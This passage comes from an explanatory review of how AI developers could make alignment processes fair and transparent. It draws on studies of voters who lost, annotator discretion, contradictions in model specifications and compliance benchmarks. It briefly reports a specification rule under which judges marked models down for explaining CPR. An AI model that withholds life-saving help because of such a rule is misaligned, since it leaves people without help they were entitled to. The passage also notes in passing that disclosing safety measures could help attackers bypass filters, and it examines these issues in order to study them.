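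On balance, people's own opinions moved toward the majority view. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become more united.

Some members of the minority may have heard a better argument and others may have given in, but their ratings can't show why they changed their minds. Private writing reduces the pressure to conform, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved simply because they had seen more statements favouring the majority.

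No decision followed from the statements, so nobody had to accept one they opposed. Tessler and colleagues point out that someone may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, even if it doesn't match their own view. A statement like that wouldn't settle what a chatbot should do when a teenager asks about ecstasy. The system could help people draft a default that fewer of them reject, but the experiments don't show how those who still reject it would react.

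### Telling people they have lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, directly studied people on the losing side of a vote. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour and the use of race and gender in hiring. Whichever way participants voted, the website showed them a result in which the majority had voted the other way.

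The researchers varied two things at random. About half the participants first gave an AI interviewer a 45-minute account of their lives and opinions. About half saw a display of other people's predicted positions, where they could read about and listen to the experiences behind those positions. The table shows the display's effect on people who had not given an interview.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | p-value |
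|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.71 is large and would put the average person who saw the display above about three quarters of those who didn't. The effect on willingness to comply was half as large and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The display had no clear effect on whether people supported the proposals, so those who trusted the decision more had not simply changed their minds about the proposals.

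Being interviewed made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on trust. It also seemed to weaken the benefit of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a developer that asks people for long, personal contributions and then decides against them could annoy the people who contributed most.

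All four groups learned that a majority had decided, so the experiment compared ways of presenting a vote, not ways of making a decision. The people who saw only the result had very little information, and one told the researchers that the other voters might not be real. Part of the display's benefit may have come from removing that doubt.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared three processes in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities, and each person tried all three processes in random order. In one, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

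People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined in, 6.9 when they had a representative and 6.1 with the single system. On a scale of procedural justice, joining in scored 0.30 standard deviations above the single system and having a representative scored 0.25 above it, but the difference between joining in and having a representative was not significant. However, someone may enjoy a discussion and still reject a budget that cuts their priority. The researchers did not arrange for people to lose or report separate results for those whose preferred budget was furthest from the final one.

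Explaining a model's behaviour may not be enough to make people accept decisions that go against them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment with about 600 people in which an AI system refused no requests, a few or many, and either explained its refusals or didn't. The explanations made no difference to people's overall evaluation of the system. But the refusals had barely lowered that evaluation, so there was little for an explanation to repair. The experiment also didn't test whether it helps to tell people who made the rule behind a refusal and how.

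### What acceptance proves

Participants in Fulay and colleagues' study trusted a result that no vote could have changed. The researchers had invented the outcome and chosen which people to display so that those people's average support matched it. This was a reasonable way to make sure everyone lost, but it also shows that a convincing presentation can increase trust in a process that gives people no influence. The students who spoke too late to change their work target made a similar mistake if they took being heard as a sign of influence.

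Anthis and colleagues found that in 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence over the budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. A person whose agent spoke first would have little chance of noticing the disadvantage, and might still rate the process as fair.

People can also go along with an unfair rule because they see no point in objecting. If a benefits office requires claimants to use one assistant, a claimant may stop complaining about its rules because she needs the money. The office's records would show no difference between her silence and acceptance.

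Rejection is just as hard to interpret. In the second veil-of-ignorance study, about seven in ten people who had chosen to maximise the harvest abandoned that principle when it would have left them worse off, even though nobody had imposed it on them. A parent with a moral conviction may agree that a vote was fair but still refuse to accept the result, because she thinks a majority has no right to permit something wrong.

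Acceptance is better evidence of fairness when people know how the decision was made and can object without losing something they need. A researcher could tell participants about any hidden flaw in the process and ask again whether they trust it. If their trust didn't fall, it would be a poor guide to whether the process was fair. OpenAI's collective alignment study provides no evidence of whether participants accepted the outcome, because the company never showed them its final proposals. Even when informed people accept a decision, that doesn't settle what people could reasonably accept.

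Acceptance has some value whether or not the process was fair, because a rule that people constantly evade may protect nobody. But a developer that treats acceptance as the goal has an incentive to present the process better instead of making it fairer.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures what the people who lost think when different processes decide the same contested default. Fulay and colleagues made everyone lose under the same method of decision. Anthis and colleagues varied the method but not who lost.

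To fill this gap, researchers could ask three groups whether a model may write political messages tailored to particular voters: a company's staff, a panel of annotators, and a representative assembly that publishes its reasons. If all three gave the same answer, the researchers could truthfully tell each person who disagreed with it that one of the groups, chosen at random, had reached it. Any difference in reactions to the three groups would then come from the process, because the answer would be the same.

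To test whether people accept decisions that go against them, researchers would need to ask participants beforehand how strongly they felt about the question and whether they saw it as a moral one. Afterwards, they could ask separately whether the process was fair, whether the answer was right and whether participants would abide by it. They could also offer participants a chance to appeal or to pay a small sum to use a different model, since people may say they accept a rule and then try to avoid it. Repeating the study over several questions would show whether people still accept decisions after losing several times in a row.

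Such an experiment would have to be large. If one process raised willingness to comply by 0.34 standard deviations compared with another, researchers would need about 136 losers per process for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Fulay and colleagues had fewer than 50 people in each group. To test the effect of moral conviction as well, researchers would need about 2,200 losers per process, assuming that half of them held the issue as a moral conviction and that this halved the effect of the process for them.

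## How to judge whether a process is fair and transparent

An outsider who wants to know whether an alignment process is fair has to examine the process itself, because people sometimes trust a process that gave them no influence and reject one that treated them well. Suppose a developer has decided how its model should help landlords write eviction letters, and a tenants' association wants to judge how the developer reached that decision. The association could ask seven questions.

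| Question | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a failure | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part, compared with who is affected? | Tenants and landlords both had a substantial role | Only staff and paying customers took part | People who think those affected should decide |
| What did the developer ask them? | Participants saw the proposed rule and its likely effects | Participants compared two letters without knowing why | People who think those affected should decide |
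| Is the aggregation rule stated? | An outsider can apply the rule to the answers and get the same decision | The developer claims "broad support" but gives no method | People who equate fairness with a good rule |
| How does each group fare? | Separate results for tenants and landlords | A single average | People who equate fairness with a good rule |
| Do refusals carry reasons? | The developer explains why it rejected an argument | The developer cites only "policy" | People who want reasons everyone could accept |
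| Can people appeal, and can the decision change? | Someone who didn't write the rule hears appeals and can change it | Complaints go into a form that nobody has to answer | People who want reasons everyone could accept |
| Does anyone independent check? | Auditors see the records and can publish what they find | Outsiders have only the company's word | Everyone |

Several of these questions are based on the conditions of accountability for reasonableness and the similar principles that de Fine Licht recommends, reworded so that an outsider can look up the answers.

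The association should compare the participants with the people the rule affects, not just with the model's users. Even a representative sample of the public may include few people who have recently faced eviction, so a developer that wants their views has to look for them. Someone who thinks experts should decide would ask instead what the experts know about housing law and whether they have ties to the developer.

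It also matters when a developer chooses its aggregation rule. In the earlier example of 23 voters, each of the three options won under some well-known rule. A developer that chooses its rule after seeing the answers can therefore pick the one that gives the result it wants.

The demand for reasons applies to a developer that turns down a proposal and to a model that turns down a request. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes a version of OpenAI's Model Spec that limited most refusals to one sentence, in which the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. This spares users a lecture, but they don't learn why the model refused or how to challenge the rule. The model could stay brief and still point to a published explanation.

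A process can be fair without passing every test, but a tenant who could lose her home has good reason to want a right of appeal.

### Results for each group

A developer might report that 80 per cent of people are satisfied with its model's defaults. The same figure can describe very different situations.

| | Satisfied among four fifths of people | Satisfied among the other fifth | Satisfied overall |
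|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Developer 2 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Developer 2 after an update | 95% | 30% | 82% |

Developer 2's overall figure is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. The update raises it to 82 but leaves the smaller group less satisfied. Someone who wants the highest average would welcome the update, while someone who applies the worst-off standard would reject it. A reader who saw only the overall figure would miss this disagreement.

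Small groups are hard to measure. A random survey of 1,000 people would include about 200 from a group that makes up 20 per cent of the population. If 40 per cent of them gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have only about 20 people in the survey, and the margin would be about 21 points. A developer that wants to know how small groups fare therefore has to recruit extra people from them.

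The choice of groups can also hide a problem, for example if a developer reports results by age and country but not by whether people rent their homes. An auditor with access to the individual answers could group them in other ways and check whether the same people lose on question after question. The association would also want evidence that doesn't depend on tenants' satisfaction, such as how often the model's letters misstate the notice period, because some tenants wouldn't recognise the mistake.

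### What a specification leaves open

A published specification gives outsiders something to criticise, but it doesn't settle how a model should behave in every case, and its rules may contradict one another. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules. They used a language model to look for situations in which two rules of equal authority apply and no reply can satisfy both. The search produced 13 possible contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

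One contradiction arises when a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code. One rule prohibits changes the user didn't request. Another is that code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. If the user's code contains an error, the model must either leave it in or make an unrequested change. The word "typically" arguably permits an exception, but the model then has to decide whether this case is typical. Xie and colleagues reported all five contradictions to OpenAI, whose staff responded positively and began discussing them internally.

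Rules can also fail to settle a case even when they don't contradict each other. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom that annotators, whether people or models, have to judge which reply is better. They compare it to the discretion of judges, who apply general laws to cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. But annotators usually record only which reply they chose, without the reasons that a judge gives and a higher court can review.

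Buyl and colleagues distinguish three situations. The principles agree if at least one favours one of two replies and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different replies, and they give no guidance if none favours either.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, the principles agree on 60, conflict on 25 and give no guidance on 15. All the conflicts are between helpfulness and caution. Two annotators judge every comparison.

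| Principles | Comparisons | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 60 | Follows them in 54 | Follows them in the same 54 |
| Conflict | 25 | Sides with caution in 20 | Sides with caution in 5 |
| Silent | 15 | Always picks the shorter reply | Always picks the longer reply |

Buyl and colleagues measure *arbitrariness* as how often an annotator goes against the principles when all of them agree. Here each annotator does so in 6 out of 60 cases, or 10 per cent. *Supremacy* is how often an annotator sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. Annotator 1 sides with caution over helpfulness in 80 per cent of conflicts, and annotator 2 in 20 per cent. The annotators make different choices in at least 15 of the conflicts and in all 15 silent cases. A developer could therefore train noticeably different models from the same published principles, depending on which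 annotator it hired.

A third measure, *discrepancy*, is the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0 per cent for identical rankings, about 50 per cent for random ones and 100 per cent for reversed ones.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs of replies. When the principles agreed on a reply, the human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in the PKU data. The table gives some of the results for Anthropic's data.

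| | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy with human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |

The reward model learned priorities fairly close to the annotators', but RLHF did not pass them on to the language model. If this happens in commercial training, an auditor would learn little about the finished model by inspecting the annotators' choices or the reward model. The evidence is limited, though, because Llama-3 8B is small and may have been bad at comparing two replies.

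"Arbitrariness" is also a harsh word for what Buyl and colleagues measured in people. The annotators had not worked from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about harm. An annotator who went against the principles may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles. Its own arbitrariness score was below 1 per cent only because the test compared its choices with its own reading of the principles. The measures would be more informative if a developer applied them to the principles its annotators used and had people check the model's readings.

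### Choices that appear only in use

Buyl and colleagues asked models to choose between two finished replies. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such tests miss some of the choices that matter, because a deployed model writes its own replies. If a tenant writes "My landlord wants me out", the model might ask where she lives, give a tentative answer, offer only general information or refuse. A test with two finished replies can't show how often the model would do each. The model's first reply also affects the rest of the conversation, so testing one reply at a time can miss problems that develop later.

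Razeghi proves that the violation rate among a fixed set of replies can differ from the rate among a model's own replies by an amount that depends on how different the two sets are. Suppose 5 per cent of the replies in a test break a rule, but 30 per cent of the replies the model writes in use are of a kind the test didn't include. In the worst case, all of those break the rule in addition to the original 5 per cent, and the true rate is 35 per cent. The proof gives the largest possible error but doesn't estimate the typical one.

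Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models' own replies to 2,360 prompts, which a language model wrote based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For their main results, a model from each developer judged whether replies followed that developer's document. The models complied 82 per cent of the time for Anthropic, 76 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. The Google figure may be unfair because it relies on 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

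A low score can also mean that a rule is badly written. OpenAI's document required models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's wording but missed its purpose.

OpenAI later published its own test, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe report compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They think the gains since GPT-4o are partly real, but the older models were at a disadvantage because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own, and got the highest score. The researchers checked the grading guides against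 human-labelled replies, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

We can learn little about any particular rule from these scores, because the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause. It also uses simple, everyday requests and weights them equally, so a model could score 89 per cent and still mishandle most eviction letters.

Outsiders may not know which rules a model was meant to follow. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead of the current ones. Xie and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version it used to train a given model. If a model breaks a rule, the association can't tell whether training failed or hadn't yet covered the rule. OpenAI could solve this by stating which version applies to each model.

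### What developers disclose now

Developers say more about how their models should behave than about the people whose judgements train them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. On average, they met about half of the 36 indicators on how people use a model and what rules govern it, but only about a quarter of the 34 on the resources used to build it.

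Three of those 34 indicators cover human-generated training data: where it comes from, what instructions the workers received, and how the company pays and protects them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. IBM scored 95 overall, so it must have met at least 29 of the 34. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper also shows that a company can describe its annotators and publish their instructions.

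The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. But Wan and colleagues also replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, so the fall probably overstates how much companies' openness declined.

A company could get a perfect score without answering all of the tenants' association's questions. None of the 100 indicators directly covers how a company combines conflicting judgements or how satisfied different groups are. Earlier editions included indicators for whether companies justified their enforcement of usage policies and allowed appeals, but the 2025 edition replaced them with indicators for how often companies enforce the policies and how the policies vary by region.

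Publishing one version of a specification also doesn't guarantee that the next will be public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic for making no public commitment to share updates to its constitution, and for leaving the model to balance conflicting principles. Anthropic has since published a new constitution.

The law adds little for the tenants' association, because the information it covers goes to government bodies, not to the public. According to Chan, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow rules related to "systemic risks", such as harmful manipulation, but a model's failure to follow the law is not one of those risks. In the United States, federal agencies can ask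 companies that sell them models how they make the models' answers factual.

### The costs of disclosure

Disclosing how an alignment process works can help people exploit it. Chan warns that a list of the measures a company monitors could help attackers bypass its safety filters. Publishing the aggregation rule also makes it easier for an organised group to misreport its preferences. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping security details private and choosing a rule that is hard to manipulate. Hiding the rule would be a poor solution because outsiders could no longer check whether the developer had followed it.

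Chan points out that developers may write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones if the public judges them by how well their models comply. A model can hardly fail a rule as vague as "be considerate". OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that one reader can write a reply to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. Auditors could apply this standard by measuring how often independent readers agree, and report the figure next to the compliance score.

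Publishing data about annotators can threaten their privacy. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, so a table that combined nationality, age and gender could identify some of them and reveal how they judged a question about abortion. A developer could publish only totals and merge the smallest groups, but merging hides how those groups fare. Letting an auditor see the individual records in confidence and report any large differences between groups would be better.

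Companies also have commercial secrets. Good alignment makes a model more useful, so a detailed account of the training would help competitors, and Chan accepts that the most significant details may be too sensitive to publish. But this is a weak reason to withhold most of the answers to the seven questions. A competitor gains little from learning whether a developer consulted tenants or why it rejected their proposal. An auditor or regulator could check the more sensitive material privately. The public would then need to know who chose the auditor, who paid for the work and whether the company could block the findings.

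### Transparent but unfair, fair but impossible to verify

A developer could disclose everything and still treat tenants unfairly. Suppose it consults 100 landlords and no tenants, and 80 of the landlords want the model to write threatening letters. The developer publishes the question, the votes, the majority rule and its reasons, and announces that it won't hear appeals. The tenants' association can see how the developer left tenants out, which may help it campaign for a change, but it has no power to make one.

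Another developer might pay tenants and landlords to attend an assembly, give them independent legal advice and adopt the rule they write. If it then says publicly only that it "worked with stakeholders", outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that made the claim up. Testing the model's letters for accuracy would show that it follows a sensible rule, but not who chose the rule.

The developer also needs to show that nobody has bypassed the assembly's rule. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Chan describes a possible safeguard in which hardware would produce a signed record, so that outsiders could confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one. The record would not reveal changes made through training, so auditors would still need access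 to the training records.

Whether the assembly was fair despite the secrecy depends on what fairness requires. Supporters of pure procedural justice could call it fair, since the developer treated the participants properly and followed their decision. It was unfair if people are owed reasons they could accept, because a landlord who wasn't there can't find out why the model refuses his request. Even if the first view is right, the developer can't expect him to believe the process was fair without evidence.
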